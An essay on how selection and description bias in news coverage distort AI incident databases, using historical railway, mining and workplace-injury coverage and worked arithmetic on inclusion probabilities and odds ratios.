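# Newspaper accident reports as a sample of real failures, and what their biases imply for AI incident databases

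## What it means to treat news reports as a sample

An AI incident database is a public collection of records of harm, or near harm, that people attribute to AI systems. The two best known are the AI Incident Database (AIID), run by a non-profit organisation, and the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor, run by the OECD, an intergovernmental policy organisation. The AIID's examples of typical entries are an autonomous car that kills a pedestrian and a facial recognition system that leads to an innocent person's arrest. Its home page showed incident number 1828 in mid-November 2026, and the OECD's monitor listed about 17,629 incidents and hazards in September 2026.

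Both databases take most of their cases from the news. Newspapers have reported factory, mine and road accidents for two centuries, and for many of those accidents an insurer, coroner or regulator also kept records, so researchers can compare the coverage with those records. Most kinds of AI failure have no such records, which makes the older comparisons some of the best evidence on what a database built from news leaves out.

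In practice, people read incident counts as if they showed how often AI fails, and how. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual survey of the field, gives 362 AIID incidents for 2025, up from 233 for 2024, and a peak of 435 in a single month for the OECD monitor. The same passage warns that AIID coverage leans towards English-language media and high-visibility incidents, but others can easily leave out that warning when they repeat the numbers. CloudTweaks' *Stanford 2026 AI Index Report* (2026), an industry blog post, says the rising curve "is not an artefact of expanded media attention" and reflects the scale of deployment. Help Net Security's *AI adoption is outpacing the safeguards around it* also attributes the increase to AI's broader presence in the world. Booth's TIME article *What the Numbers Show About AI's Harms* (2026) opens with similar counts as a sign that AI's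 potential for harm has become clearer, but later reports that Daniel Atherton, an AIID editor, attributes part of the rise to closer media scrutiny.

Any of these readings could be partly right. We cannot tell which from the count, because more failures, more use, more reporters covering AI and a busier editor would all raise it.

### Five terms

An **AI incident** is an event in which someone alleges that the development, use or malfunction of an AI system caused harm or nearly caused it. The *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) counts a factory robot that moves dangerously until a nearby worker cuts its power as a near harm, but usually not a robot that detects its own abnormal movement and shuts down. The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* uses "incident" only for events that led to actual harm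 and "hazard" for those that could have, so the robot stopped by the worker could be an incident in one database and a hazard in the other. In aviation, "incident" means only a near miss, so a cockpit fire is an incident if the crew puts it out quickly and an accident if it burns them.

An **incident database** is a collection of records about individual failures that people keep to learn from the failures or count them. People who build these databases for AI most often have in mind the US National Transportation Safety Board's file of air accidents, which investigators can search by weather, aircraft and phase of flight.

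A **reference record** is a list of real events that researchers believe is nearly complete and use to check news coverage. A labour inspectorate's register of deaths at work could serve as one if the law requires employers to report every death.

**Selection bias** is the distortion that arises when some kinds of event are more likely to be recorded than others. For example, a local paper might report a boiler explosion but not the fingers crushed in workplace accidents that year.

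**Description bias** is distortion in how newspapers describe the events they cover. A newspaper might blame the dead stoker for an explosion that inspectors later trace to a corroded plate.

A database can have either bias without the other. Description bias is harder to detect from the database alone, because a wrong cause can look as plausible as a right one. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) points out that entries drawn from news lack activity logs and details of the system and its tools, yet people still assign causes to them. For example, a chatbot's offensive remarks about minority groups were recorded as a case of "distributional bias". That label may be correct, but a news story is weak evidence for it.

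### Inclusion probability

Selection bias has a simple arithmetic. The inclusion probability of a kind of failure is the chance that a real failure of that kind ends up in the database. Write N_A for the number of real failures of type A and p_A for their inclusion probability. On average the database will hold N_A·p_A of them, and their share of all its records will be roughly

share of type A = N_A·p_A ÷ Σ N_k·p_k

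where the sum on the right runs over every type k, A included.

Suppose a technology produces 1,000 minor failures and 10 severe ones in a year. Each minor failure has a 0.2% chance of reaching the database, and each severe one has a 90% chance.

| | Real failures | True share | Inclusion probability | Expected records | Share of database |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | 1,000 | 99% | 0.2% | 2 | 18% |
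| Severe | 10 | 1% | 90% | 9 | 82% |

Even if every record in this database were accurate, a reader who treated the records as representative of the technology's failures would believe that four in five failures are severe, when only one in a hundred is.

The ratio of the two probabilities, here 90 to 0.2, or 450, distorts the database's mix of severe and minor failures. One severe failure actually occurs for every hundred minor ones, but the database has nine for every two, so the odds are 450 times higher. If both probabilities had been 0.2%, the database would have been nearly empty, but its mix would have been right on average. A larger database would not correct the mix, since ten times as many failures would produce about 110 records, still 82% severe.

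A gap of 450 to one between the inclusion probabilities of severe and minor failures is probably not far-fetched. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) describes six filters that a failure must pass to enter a public database. Someone has to be able to detect the harm and then recognise it as an AI failure. A record of it has to exist and survive, and has to reach a person who reports it. The database has to pick up the report, and the report has to fit the database's scope. The losses multiply, so if a severe failure clears each filter 98% of the time, its inclusion probability is about 89%. If a minor failure clears each filter 35% of the time, its inclusion probability is near 0.2%.

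For some harms the real inclusion probability seems to be far lower. Mengesha and colleagues estimated that in 2025 there were about 4 million conversations in which a chatbot encouraged a US user's suicidal thoughts or self-harm, or failed to discourage them. Their search of the AIID for that year found 12 matching entries. Three were safety tests and three were composite reports, which describe a pattern rather than one event. That leaves six entries about individual people, or 1.5 per million conversations. The 4 million is a rough extrapolation from figures that OpenAI published about its own users and could easily be off by a factor of two, but no plausible correction would bring the inclusion probability anywhere near 0.2%. A conversation that ends in a death is many times more likely to be included, because lawsuits and front-page stories follow.

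### Representative of what?

Survey designers also give people different chances of selection, often on purpose, but they know those chances and can correct for them by dividing each count by its probability. Dividing the table's two minor records by 0.002 recovers the true count of 1,000. Each failure also has some probability of appearing in the news, but nobody chose that probability and it is mostly unknown. Even when it is known, a probability this small makes the estimate unreliable, because each minor record stands for 500 real failures. In about one year in seven, the database would by chance contain no minor failures, and the corrected estimate for that year would be zero.

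Whether a news-based database is representative therefore depends on the question it is used to answer. The imaginary database above holds nine of the ten severe failures. That is nearly a complete list for an engineer whose job is to prevent deaths, and the 998 missing minor failures matter little unless they are early warnings of the severe ones. But a manager who wants to know how often the technology breaks down would see only 11 of the 1,010 failures and would budget for the wrong repairs.

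Real collections are also more useful for some questions than for others. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), a study of 1,331 incidents involving children and AI, acknowledges that its method favours acute, legally visible and socially alarming events. A child's growing dependence on a chatbot rarely produces a single reportable event. Researchers can therefore learn a fair amount from the collection about sudden harms that reach courts and newsrooms, but little about how ordinary use affects children.

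### Four things people want from a database

A report can serve as **proof that a failure can happen**, which was the AIID's original purpose. *Preventing Repeated Real World AI Failures by Cataloging Incidents* (McGregor, 2021) introduced the database to show what can go wrong when someone deploys a given system. In one of its examples, a social network is about to launch automatic translation. Its risk officer searches for "translate" and finds the case of a man who was arrested after his "good morning" post was translated as "attack them". One such case is enough, whatever its inclusion probability. Only description bias can undermine the proof, if the mistranslation did not in fact cause the arrest.

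A lack of reports doesn't show that a failure has never happened. If each occurrence has a 0.2% chance of being recorded, a failure that has happened 100 times has an 82% chance of leaving no record. Atherton and McGregor therefore warn researchers not to take a lack of records as evidence that a sector or country has no incidents.

An incident tracker at MIT sorts AIID entries by type and reports that the proportion involving fraud, scams and targeted manipulation rose every year from 2021 to 2025, while the proportion due to a lack of capability or robustness fell. Real incidents could have shifted in the same way. But because the shares must add up to 100%, the share of robustness failures would also fall if journalists took more interest in deepfake scams, even if no system had become more robust.

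Editors' choices also affect which incidents a database contains. In *AI Incident Roundup*, Atherton (2026) describes working backwards through local reporting from Kosovo after noticing some manipulated election videos there. Of the 25 political and influence-operation cases that the AIID added between May and July 2026, 14 concern Kosovo, so a chart of that quarter by topic or country would reflect one editor's decision to search there. The search preserved cases that international media had ignored, but Atherton states that such clusters do not measure how often harms occur.

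Uneven news coverage can distort an overall rate even when the rates within each type of incident are accurate. In *Whose Risks Count?*, Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026) merged three databases into 9,001 incidents and compared them with the risks that companies disclose to US investors. Of the 1,901 incidents they could match with filings, half belonged to a type of risk that the company had never disclosed. That figure is an average across types, weighted by how common each type is in the database. Filings covered the risk type of 67% of system failures, such as errors and attacks, but of only 2% of harms to things like the information ecosystem or democratic processes. News coverage probably misses these diffuse harms more often, in which case the true undisclosed share is above half. The 67% and the 2% would still be accurate, provided that the press covers disclosed and undisclosed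 risks about equally within each type.

A news-based count is the number of failures, N, multiplied by the probability that a failure is included, p. A change in the count is therefore a fair guide to a change in N as long as p stays constant, however small p is. This is the best argument for using news-based data, and Mengesha and colleagues rely on it when they prefer trends to absolute levels. But the condition is demanding. AIID incidents rose by 55% from 2024 to 2025, and a rise in p from 0.20% to 0.31% would produce that increase with no change in the number of failures. It is also possible that p fell. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a proposal for insuring AI agents, notes that public attention inflates AIID counts, while growing familiarity with AI may make each new failure less newsworthy. The OECD adds that incidents have declined as a share of all AI news, even as they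 seem to attract more attention.

A **rate per use** is what most people mean when they ask whether a technology is safe, and it requires the most information. McGregor cites the standard example, that deaths per passenger mile in air travel have fallen 81-fold since 1970. Calculating that figure required a nearly complete count of deaths and a count of passenger miles. A news-based AI database contains an unknown fraction of failures and no measure of exposure, the amount of activity in which a failure could have happened. The amount of harm covered by one record also varies. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026), which catalogues failures of AI agents, gives a malware campaign one record however many victims it had, and states that its counts are not estimates of incidence, prevalence or vendor risk. It also observes that companies with mature disclosure programmes become more visible. A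 developer with twice as many records as its rival may have a worse product, twice the customers, or a greater willingness to disclose failures.

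## Why newspapers report some accidents and not others: theory and history

A failure usually has to interest a journalist before it can reach a news-based database. Since the 1960s, sociologists and media researchers have tried to explain what interests journalists, and most of their explanations imply something about which accidents get reported. Hardly any of these researchers had a full list of accidents to check their explanations against. Officials compiled such lists for Britain's railways and mines, and the lists show how many deaths occurred outside the famous disasters.

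### News values

Media researchers use the term "news values" for the features that make journalists more likely to report an event. *The Structure of Foreign News* (Galtung and Ruge, 1965) gives the best-known list, which has twelve factors. The paper compares selecting news to turning a radio dial past many stations and stopping at a signal that is strong, clear, familiar or surprising. The factors include the size of an event, how rare or unexpected it is, how culturally close it is to readers, how negative it is, and whether a specific person caused it.

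The factor they call frequency is the time an event takes to unfold. A newspaper is most likely to report an event if that time is close to the gap between two issues. A murder fits between one day's paper and the next, but a dam takes years to build, so the paper reports only its opening. By this reasoning, a daily is more likely to report a boiler explosion than a lung disease that takes twenty years to kill a miner.

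Galtung and Ruge expected the factors that make an event newsworthy to also affect how journalists write about it. Journalists would stress those factors, and everyone who handled the story afterwards, from the press agency to the reader, would select and exaggerate in the same way. If they were right, selection bias and description bias have a common cause, and a database editor who works from press reports adds another round of selection and exaggeration.

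Galtung and Ruge had little evidence for their factors, which they called "common-sense perception psychology", and no observations of journalists at work. Their data were 1,262 cuttings from four Norwegian newspapers about crises in the Congo, Cuba and Cyprus, and they acknowledged having no baseline of what had happened there. Harcup and O'Neill tested the list on three British national dailies in *What Is News?* (2001) and revised it, then tested the revision in a second article, *What is news?* (2016). Later lists include celebrity and entertainment. But all these studies examined published news, which can show that most of a newspaper's accident stories involve a death, but not how many deaths its reporters passed over.

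Bednarek and Caple (2017), in *Delving into the Discourse*, object that Galtung and Ruge write as if newsworthiness were a property of the event itself. The objection seems fair for accidents. A roof fall that kills one man may be the main story in his town's weekly paper and of no interest to a London daily, so there is no single probability that "the press" will report it.

### Severity

Galtung and Ruge assume that an event must reach some threshold of size before a newspaper reports it, and that bigger events then get more coverage. Because this applies to each event separately, thirty roof falls that kill one miner each should get less coverage than one explosion that kills thirty. A sudden increase also counts, so the first death in a safe factory could be bigger news than another death in a dangerous mine.

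If newspapers covered accidents that killed ten people no more often than accidents of the same kind in the same area that killed one, that would count against the theory. A single exception would prove very little, because Galtung and Ruge suppose that a high score on one factor can make up for a low score on another. If a story needed six of the twelve factors, it could have exactly six in 924 different ways. Someone who finds a trivial accident on a front page can nearly always find a factor to explain it, such as a famous victim. Testing the prediction therefore requires coverage rates over many accidents.

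### Novelty and repetition

If surprise makes news, a kind of failure should get less coverage as it becomes ordinary. Galtung and Ruge give the example of a battle in which someone dies every minute. A newspaper would report the battle and not each death. Repeated AI failures may also stop being reported individually. Some of the AIID's entries on chatbots and self-harm are already composite reports.

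Two other factors on the list, continuity and consonance, have the opposite effect. Continuity means that a subject already in the headlines stays news for a while, even if later events are much smaller. Consonance means that people notice what they already expect. For some time after a famous crash, a minor crash of the same kind may therefore be more likely than before to be reported.

In *Up and Down with Ecology*, Downs (1972) describes a similar rise and fall in public attention to whole social problems, which he calls the issue-attention cycle. At first only experts and interest groups worry about a problem. Then dramatic events alarm the public, who expect a quick solution. As people realise what they would have to give up to solve the problem, they become discouraged, anxious or bored, and their attention moves to a newer one. Attention to the original problem stays low, but usually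 higher than before the cycle began, and the agencies and programmes that governments created at the peak tend to survive.

Downs also thinks conditions are usually far worse before the public takes an interest than when it does. If so, reports could surge while a problem is getting better. The cycle mostly affects problems that hurt a minority, come from arrangements that benefit many other people, and are not exciting in themselves. Deaths among railway workers fit that description well.

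Peters and Hogwood (1985), in *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle*, looked for the cycle in changes to US federal organisations. They found that these changes peaked at the height of public concern or just after it. This timing makes accidents harder to study, because official records may become good only when newspaper coverage is starting to decline.

The theory predicts that repetition lowers the coverage rate, the share of failures that newspapers report. This rate can fall even while the number of reported cases rises. Suppose a failure happens 50 times in one year and newspapers report 20% of the cases, or 10. Some years later it happens 500 times and they report 4%, or 20. The number of reported cases has doubled, while the number of failures has risen tenfold. A coverage rate that stayed level or kept rising for years would count against the theory, provided the failures had not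 become more severe.

### Blame

Galtung and Ruge thought that newspapers favour events that specific people caused, partly because a story about a person needs only one interview, while a story about how an industry works needs many. They concluded that an accident attributed to a technical error has to be worse than one attributed to a person to make the news. If newspapers reported accidents with the same death toll equally often, whether or not anyone seemed to be at fault, that would be evidence against their view.

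This trade-off could mislead people who analyse a database built from news. Suppose that 10% of 1,000 accidents are fatal and 10% have an obvious culprit, and that the two features are independent. Ten accidents then have both features, 90 are only fatal, 90 only have a culprit, and 810 have neither. If newspapers report every accident with at least one of the features, they will report 190. All 90 reported accidents without a culprit are fatal, compared with 10 of the 100 with one. A researcher who had only the reports might conclude that technical faults are ten times as deadly as human ones, when they are equally deadly. Statisticians call this effect Berkson's paradox.

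Who is to blame may also matter. Molotch and Lester (1973), in *Accidents, Scandals, and Routines*, argue that news results from people's efforts to shape what others experience. They call a press conference a routine event because the people who hold it also want it in the news. An accident, in their sense, becomes news without any planning by the people who caused it. A scandal is a deliberate act that somebody else exposes. For example, American officials knew in 1968 that soldiers had killed at least 100 Vietnamese at My Lai, but most Americans heard of it almost two years later, after a veteran published an account.

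Officials and large companies supply most of the routine events in the news. Relying on them suits reporters, because a government press office with regular hours and prepared statements makes their day more predictable. *Making News by Doing Work* (Tuchman, 1973) discusses how hard it is for people to control their own time when their daily work is other people's emergencies. According to Molotch and Lester, an accident disrupts this arrangement for a while. Nobody in power has an account prepared, so people whom reporters usually ignore can get their own accounts reported until the company and the government regain control of the story.

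### The Santa Barbara oil spill

In *Accidental News* (1975), Molotch and Lester tested these ideas on the oil spill that began at a Union Oil platform off Santa Barbara, California, in January 1969. The local newspaper published 860 stories about the spill in two years. Student assistants listed 598 happenings from these stories, such as a visit by an official or a petition. Molotch and Lester took a random sample of 195 happenings and searched 19 other newspapers for each one.

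On average, the other newspapers covered 7.7% of the sample. The *San Francisco Chronicle* covered 27%, the *New York Times* 11%, and the London *Times* only one of the 195 happenings. Coverage across all 19 newspapers also fell steeply, from about 28% of what they could have covered in the first few weeks to about 3% in the last period, which ended in December 1970. The *New York Times* covered half at first and none by the end.

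Each percentage is a share of what the local paper was still reporting, so the fall cannot be due simply to fewer events. It is good evidence that distant newspapers lose interest in a failure before it is over. Few readers elsewhere learned, for example, that the criminal charges ended in a fine of $500 for each company. But the later events, such as legislation and court cases, were also less dramatic than oil on a beach, so some of the fall may reflect frequency and severity more than lost interest.

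The local paper and the other newspapers in the sample also differed in whom they covered. In the local paper, oil companies and federal officials were the subject 57 times, and conservationists and local officials 46 times. In the other newspapers, the counts were 132 and 13. Roughly the same split in both would have counted against the theory.

The idea that an accident briefly opens the news to outsiders has much weaker support. Conservationists and local officials averaged three reports in other newspapers per happening in the first weeks, and about 0.2 afterwards. The average for oil companies and federal officials fell less sharply, from about 7 to 1.6. The theory implies this pattern, but the figure of three comes from a single happening.

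The study also doesn't show how many oil spills go unreported, because every item in it concerns one spill that was already national news. And it depended on unusually thorough local coverage. In an earlier study of a nerve gas leak in Utah, Lester found that the local press covered the leak much less than some newspapers elsewhere did, apparently because the area depended economically on the Defense Department. A researcher who used the local paper there as a reference record would have missed much of what happened.

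### Deaths on the railways

Britain's Board of Trade, the government department that oversaw railways, collected figures on everyone who died on them. Its *Report upon the Accidents which have occurred on Railways* for 1856 lists 281 deaths, including 142 "servants" (the companies' term for their employees), 67 trespassers and 27 passengers. Only 8 of the passengers, or 3% of all the dead, died from causes beyond their control, nearly all in collisions and derailments. Under any of the theories above, a crash that kills blameless passengers is the most likely of these accidents to make the news.

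In 1856 about five railway servants died for every passenger, and in 1906 the ratio was still more than two to one. *A Board of Trade return*, a press summary of the figures for 1906, lists 1,169 deaths from railway traffic, including 166 passengers and 438 servants. It lists another 45 servants who died on railway premises in accidents that did not involve moving vehicles, so even an official total depends on what officials decide to include. Collisions involving passenger trains killed 12 passengers in 1875 but only 2 in 1912, according to Hansard (1913), the record of British parliamentary debates.

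Officials themselves treated accidents to workers separately. The government's returns for 1841, reproduced on the history website The Peel Web, classed them as "not involving danger to the Public". In 1856 the Board of Trade attributed 112 of the 142 workers' deaths to the workers' own misconduct or lack of caution. Twelve of those men died while coupling moving vehicles, even though the Board described the design of the couplings as a frequent cause of accidents to staff in the same report. Blaming the dead worker may well reduce coverage, because it leaves reporters with nobody else to hold responsible. Galtung and Ruge's list does not include this kind of blame as a separate factor.

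The Board sent inspectors to some accidents and not others, and this selection can be measured. A minister told Parliament that 232 servants died in accidents involving moving railway vehicles between August 1895 and February 1896 (Hansard). Four of them died in train accidents, and inspectors held inquiries into all four cases. Inspectors or their assistants looked into only 42 of the other 228 deaths, or 18%.

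A longer series, in Hansard's *Accidents to railway servants*, shows how the share changed.

| Year | Servants' deaths | Deaths in accidents with an inquiry | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1896 | 447 | 76 | 17% |
| 1901 | 511 | 101 | 20% |
| 1906 | 438 | 157 | 36% |
| All years, 1896–1906 | 5,241 | 1,274 | 24% |

Railway workers' deaths fell slightly in those ten years, but someone who had counted only the deaths that led to inquiries would have thought the work had become twice as deadly. The number of inquiries had jumped even more sharply earlier. Hansard's *Fatalities among railway servants* gives 8 investigations for 473 deaths in 1894, and 70 for 430 in 1895. A likely reason is that the government had hired staff to investigate deaths. Esbester's *Business, the State, and Railway Employee* mentions that the government appointed two inspectors to investigate employee casualties at some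 point before 1898.

### Deaths in the mines

The best-known coal mining disasters are mostly explosions, such as the one at West Stanley in County Durham in 1909, but most miners who died underground were killed in other ways. Of the 994 underground deaths in British mines in 1929, falls of ground caused 579, haulage accidents 220, and explosions 34 (Hansard, 1930). The proportions could be quite different in another year, because one large explosion can kill far more than 34 people. But over the whole twentieth century, ground falls killed 50,000 people in US coal mines, more than all other kinds of underground accident together, according to Mark and Barczak's *The Impact of Ground Control Research*.

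Most of these falls were probably small. National figures from New Zealand at least separate single deaths from mass ones. *Coal and coal mining*, an entry in the online encyclopaedia Te Ara, reports that 98 of the 141 miners who died there between 1900 and 1914 died alone. Mark (2024) notes that people once considered roof falls inevitable and unpredictable. A death that seems inevitable is neither surprising nor anyone's fault, and a single death is also less severe than a mass one. All three explanations therefore predict that roof falls will get little coverage, so we cannot use the history of mining to determine which matters most.

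The official returns show which deaths reporters could have written about, but they don't count newspaper articles. A local weekly may well have given a paragraph to many of the accidents that killed one person. Finding out how many requires matching deaths with stories one by one, as later researchers have done.

### Inquests, inquiries and trials

A coroner's inquest makes a death easier for a newspaper to report. The court hears evidence in public about how the person died, and the hearing is an event with a date and a place even if nobody saw the accident or the disease took months to kill. In an afternoon, one reporter can collect sworn accounts from named witnesses and a verdict that removes much of the ambiguity.

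Esbester's *I heard the sound of the train* describes the inquest on Ada Davies, a 59-year-old gatekeeper who died at a Welsh level crossing in March 1922. Her blind son testified that he heard the train and then the crash, and shouted to her but got no answer. Testimony like this gives a reporter a person to write about, even though the death of one crossing keeper would score low on nearly every news value.

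The railway figures for 1896 to 1906 do not support the idea that a hearing was enough to get an accident into the papers. The minister who supplied them did not know how many inquests there had been, but thought it safe to assume that every fatal accident to a railway servant led to one. If nearly all 5,241 deaths had an inquest, the existence of a hearing cannot explain why some became widely known and others did not. The amount of official attention did vary. Coroners could ask the Board of Trade to send an expert assessor, and they did so in cases that accounted for only 27 of the deaths.

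Hearings can also go unreported outside the area. The Santa Barbara sample included a Supreme Court hearing and a congressional hearing about the spill, and none of the 19 other newspapers reported either. A hearing seems to make coverage easier for journalists but doesn't guarantee it. Many AI failures don't lead to a hearing at all. No coroner examines a wrong answer from a chatbot unless somebody dies, so a lawsuit is often the first public event a reporter can attend.

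The lack of hearings probably affected one of the earliest accident series compiled from news. In 1835 John Sykes used newspaper reports to estimate how many coal miners had died in accidents in north-east England. Spartacus Educational's *The Coal Industry in the 19th Century (Classroom Activity)* reproduces his totals: 47 deaths for 1770–1784, 170 for 1785–1799, 323 for 1800–1814 and 587 for 1815–1829. Inquests on miners who died at work were not customary in that coalfield until 1813, and local newspapers had tended to play down explosions. More inquests could account for some of the increase after 1814, but not for most of the sevenfold rise before it. That earlier rise could have come from more mining, more dangerous mining, or newspapers becoming more willing to print bad news about local employers, and Sykes's totals are equally compatible with all three.

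## Comparing the mix of injuries in newspapers with official statistics

Researchers can compare newspapers with official records without tracing individual accidents. They collect articles about, for example, injuries at work, and code each one by whether anyone died, the sex of the injured person, the industry and the type of injury. Then they compare the percentage of articles in each category with the percentage in an official count. For injuries at work, that count usually comes from a workers' compensation board, a public insurer that covers injured workers' lost wages and treatment.

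We can express the result for deaths as an odds ratio:

odds ratio = (articles about deaths ÷ articles about other injuries) ÷ (official deaths ÷ official injuries)

If every reported event gets one article and the official count is complete, this odds ratio equals the probability that newspapers report a death divided by the probability that they report an injury. Random gaps in the archive of articles would not change the ratio. But it doesn't give the coverage rates on its own. An odds ratio of 400 could mean that newspapers report 80% of deaths and 0.2% of injuries, or 8% and 0.02%. To find out which, researchers have to check whether individual deaths appeared in the news.

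### Four Canadian comparisons

Gawley and Dixon (2016) coded 304 articles from 2007 to 2012 covering Ontario's nine most populous cities and compared them with the provincial compensation board's records. Newspapers favoured sudden, traumatic injuries and largely left out women. They gave too much space to manufacturing and other goods-producing work, transport and resource extraction, and too little to services. The ages of the injured people matched the official figures, so this kind of comparison doesn't always show a distortion.

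Barnetson and Foster applied a similar design to the whole country in *If it bleeds, it leads* (2015), using 245 English-language articles from 2009 to 2014. Deaths made up 61.2% of the articles but only 0.4% of official injuries, according to figures Barnetson presented in a 2019 talk. In their textbook *Health and Safety in Canadian Workplaces*, Barnetson and Foster note that sprains and strains account for 47.6% of all injuries, but newspapers ignored them entirely. Health care, social services and retail also got much less coverage than their injuries warranted.

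*Buried and Forgotten*, a separate study of Alberta by the same two researchers, used 162 articles from the same years. Nearly 78% of these were about deaths (Cottrill, 2016, *Alberta media present skewed picture of workplace injury*). Construction, mining and oil dominated the articles, although health care, retail, manufacturing and government had far more incidents than mining and oil.

*Dead quiet in the hinterlands* (2016), a study of 409 reports from western Canada, found the same preferences and no significant difference between urban and rural newspapers, although the researchers had expected one. A small-town weekly with little other news might have had room to report an injury like a broken wrist. But the weeklies could still have reported a much larger share of both deaths and injuries than the city papers did, since a proportional increase in both would not change the mix.

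These four studies are not independent of one another. In a corrigendum to *If it bleeds, it leads*, Barnetson and Foster acknowledged that Gawley and Dixon's work inspired their concept and method. Three of the studies also cover the same years and include Alberta, so their samples may share some articles. The Ontario study is the best check on the others because a different team collected its articles, although four of its six years overlap with theirs.

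| | Share of articles | Share of official injuries | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths, Canada | 61.2% | 0.4% | 393 |
| Deaths, Alberta | 78% | under 1% | over 350 |
| Men, Canada | 95.6% | 62.9% | 13 |
| Men, Alberta | 91.7% | 67.3% | 5 |
| Traumatic injuries, Alberta | 58% | under 18% | over 6 |

### The odds ratio for deaths in Alberta

A press release about the Alberta report, reposted by the union federation NUPGE (2016), gives rounder numbers: deaths were less than 1% of incidents and almost 80% of articles. If we take these as exactly 1% and 80%, the arithmetic is:

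- odds in the newspapers: 80 ÷ 20 = 4
- odds in the official count: 1 ÷ 99 = 0.0101
- odds ratio: 4 ÷ 0.0101 = 396

So there were about 400 times as many articles per death as per injury, close to the 450 to one assumed for the imaginary database above.

The true odds ratio is probably higher, because "less than 1%" is only an upper limit. *Media influences on worker perceptions of injury* (Barnetson, Foster and Matsunaga-Turnbull, 2018) gives an official ratio of one death for every 384 serious injuries in Alberta, compared with three deaths for every injury in the newspapers. That makes the odds ratio 3 × 384, or about 1,150. Because deaths are so rare, the result depends heavily on how serious injuries are defined. Alberta counts injuries that require time off or modified duties. Counting only those that require time off would leave fewer injuries per death and lower the odds ratio, even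 if newspaper coverage stayed the same.

One incident can also produce several articles. A newspaper may report a death the next day, again when the government charges the employer, and again when a court imposes a fine. If each reported death produced four articles and each reported injury only one, the odds ratio for incidents would be a quarter of the ratio for articles, or about 100 using the rounder numbers and 290 using the more precise ones. Four is probably too many, since Barnetson says follow-up stories are rare. Repeat coverage can't explain the whole effect, because that would take about 400 articles per death, and the Alberta sample had 162 articles in total.

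The Alberta figures also allow a rough guess at how many deaths and injuries newspapers cover. Barnetson and colleagues found an average of 32 indexed articles a year, compared with 44,543 serious injuries in 2016. If 78% of the articles were about deaths, about 25 would be about deaths and 7 about injuries. One death per 384 injuries implies about 116 deaths, so there was roughly one indexed article for every five deaths and one for every 6,000 injuries. Real coverage could be higher, because newspapers don't submit every article for indexing, or lower, because several articles may be about the same death.

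### How much of the skew is severity?

Women suffered 37.1% of the injuries in Canada's official statistics but appeared in only 4.4% of the articles. Part of this gap follows from the newspapers' preference for deaths rather than a separate bias against women, because men suffer most fatal accidents at work. In the United States, women accounted for 8% of job-related deaths from 1992 to 1996 but slightly over a third of injuries and illnesses that led to days off, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Job-related deaths are less likely for women* (1998).

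If women also account for 8% of deaths at work in Canada, and newspapers prefer deaths but otherwise ignore sex, women's share of the articles would be 0.612 × 8% + 0.388 × 37.1%, or about 19%. The preference for deaths would explain the drop from 37% to 19%, but not the drop from 19% to 4.4%. For Alberta, the same calculation predicts 13%, and the real figure was 8.3%. Some of the remaining gap probably comes from the kinds of non-fatal injury that newspapers choose, such as burns and crushed limbs on building sites. The rows of the table therefore overlap, so multiplying 393 by 13 to compare a man's death with a woman's sprain would count much of the same preference twice.

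Officials do some of the selecting before a journalist is involved. Reporters and editors told Barnetson and Foster that they depend heavily on government press releases, partly because almost no Canadian newspaper still has a labour reporter. The government tends to issue a release only when someone has died or the injury was dramatic, as in a fire or an explosion. A reporter who relied only on these releases would write mostly about deaths, even with no interest in severity.

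Workers' beliefs about injuries resemble newspaper coverage in several ways. Barnetson and colleagues asked 2,000 Alberta workers to estimate the number of serious injuries in the province each year. The average answer was 5,545, about an eighth of the official figure. The workers also guessed one death for every 44 injuries, and most named construction, mining and petroleum, and agriculture and forestry as the most injurious industries. Newspapers covered those three most, but none of them was among the three with the highest injury rates. Workers who had recently been injured were no more accurate.

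The survey can't show that newspapers caused these errors. *Judged Frequency of Lethal Events* (Lichtenstein, Slovic and colleagues, 1978) found that people tend to overestimate rare causes of death and underestimate common ones, so workers might overestimate deaths even if they never read a newspaper. The surveyed workers also guessed that women suffer 33.8% of serious injuries, which is almost exactly right and far from the newspapers' 8.3%.

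### When every case is a death

Comparing only deaths holds severity constant, at least for the victim. Combs and Slovic compared causes of death in American newspapers and official statistics in 1979. In a passage reproduced on the website *Charting Death*, they report that diseases killed almost 1,000 times as many people as homicide, but newspapers ran about three times as many articles about homicide, or about 3,000 times as many per death. Homicide articles also tended to be more than twice as long.

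A successor, Our World in Data's *Does the news reflect what we die from?* (2025), compares US death records with coverage in the *New York Times*, the *Washington Post* and Fox News. Heart disease caused 29% of deaths but received 4.1% of the *New York Times*'s coverage of causes of death, according to a summary in the Catalan newspaper Ara (2025). Homicide caused less than 1% of deaths but received 52% of such coverage on Fox News. Terrorism caused less than 0.001% of deaths but received 18% of such coverage in the *New York Times*, at least 18,000 times its share of deaths.

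An earlier analysis with the same title, published by the World Economic Forum (2019), put the ratio for terrorism at almost 4,000. So few Americans die in terrorist attacks in most years that a small change in the number of deaths can multiply this ratio. The more than fourfold difference between the two analyses therefore does not show that newspaper coverage of terrorism grew by that much. The ratio for heart disease is much steadier because it is based on hundreds of thousands of deaths.

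Homicide and terrorism are both sudden and have a culprit, so these comparisons cannot separate the effect of blame on coverage from the effect of surprise. Lazarus, Miller and colleagues (2022), in *Racial and incident discrepancies in news media reporting*, give a finer breakdown for children's deaths in the US state of Georgia. They searched the websites of local television stations in five cities for stories about deaths between 2014 and 2018, removed duplicates, and compared the number of deaths in the news with totals from death certificates, without linking individual cases.

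| Cause of death | Age | Official deaths | Deaths in the news | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sudden unexpected infant death | under 1 | 524 | 10 | 1.9% |
| Drowning | 0–18 | 211 | 17 | 8.1% |
| Motor vehicle collision | 0–18 | 649 | 74 | 11.4% |
| Homicide | 1–18 | 402 | 59 | 14.7% |
| Fire | 0–18 | 55 | 11 | 20% |
| Homicide | under 1 | 59 | 15 | 25% |

Sudden unexpected infant death includes cot death, accidental suffocation in bed and deaths from unknown causes. Stations were 13 times as likely to report the homicide of an infant as a death of this kind. The real gap may be larger, because the official total left out two of the codes doctors use for such deaths. Blame can't explain the whole order of the list, because fires, which often have no culprit, received slightly more coverage than homicides of older children. With only 55 fire deaths, though, that difference could be chance.

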